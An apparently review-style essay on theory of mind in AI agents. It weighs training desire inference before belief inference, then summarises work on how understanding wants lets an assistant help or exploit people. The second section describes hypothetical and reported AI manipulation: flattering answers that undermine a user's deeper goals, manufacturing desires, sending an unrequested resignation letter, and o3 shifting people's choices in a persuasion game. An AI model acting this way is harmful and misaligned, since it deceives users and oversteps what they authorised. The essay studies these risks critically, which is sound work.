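
Since most psychologists think children understand desires before beliefs, developers might test and train agents in the same order. The best argument for this is that understanding desires is enough when everyone has the same information. In both the burrito kitchen and the building task, the partners saw the same scene, so an agent could usefully infer goals without working out what its partner believed. Agents that serve people will also encounter wishes that nobody has stated, and existing benchmarks contain few good tests of whether a model can recognise an unusual preference.

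The main argument against inferring partners' desires is that in many teams those desires aren't hidden. A developer can assign each agent a goal and tell the others what it is, and agents can announce what their users want. Most known failures also involve knowledge rather than desires. In EnactToM, the simulated house, agents failed to tell partners what they needed to know, and in EAST, the word game, they lost track of what their partners knew about them. This evidence is somewhat one-sided, because agents had little chance to misjudge a desire in either test.

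Training on desires first could also teach an agent to assume that its partner shares its knowledge. The agent would then misread the desires of a misinformed partner, as with Anna's swapped drawers. If its training included only scenes that everyone could see, this assumption would always work, so training would not require the agent to learn another method.

None of these studies compares agents trained on desires first with agents trained in another order. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained their model on its partner's reasoning as a whole, and its answers about both desires and beliefs improved. Testing desires first still makes sense for agents whose partners have hidden goals, because an agent that can't infer a goal when all the facts are shared is unlikely to do so when its partner may be misinformed. The case for training in that order is weaker, and developers would do better to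 include misinformed partners from the start.

### Serving people's wants and exploiting them

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) discusses how an agent that understands what people want can help them more, but can also use that understanding against them. A user who writes "Help me file my tax return" may want to find an adviser, complete the form or learn how the system works. An assistant will be more useful if it infers which of these the user wants. If it infers wrongly and can act on its own, it may do harm. For example, it might treat a complaint about a boss as a wish to resign and send a resignation letter.

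An assistant can infer a user's desires correctly and still serve the wrong one. In Street's example, someone wants to vote for the candidate who would do most for the community, but also likes answers that confirm their existing political views. A system that predicts which answers will please this person can satisfy the immediate desire while undermining the more important one. Companies or political campaigns could use the same ability to create desires, for example for a product, and the user might never notice. An assistant should also recognise some desires, such as a wish to hurt someone, so that it can refuse to help.

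An assistant that understands what each of several people wants could help them reach a compromise. But if it relies on unstated wishes it has inferred, the people affected can't easily check or challenge its decisions. An agent that works for only one side could use the same understanding to get that side a better deal, which would put people without such an agent at a disadvantage.

Street's paper analyzes possible effects and reports no experiments, but later results support parts of it. The training in *TOM2VEC* raised a model's success at decoding a teammate's secret messages from 10% to 15%, and at intercepting other players' messages from 87% to 94%. It also increased the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 62% to 71%, and raised both the model's own score and the average score of all parties. But manipulation may not require an accurate understanding of what someone wants.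 In the persuasion game, o3 often changed people's choices without first asking what they knew or cared about, so a poor score on desire attribution would not show that a model is harmless.
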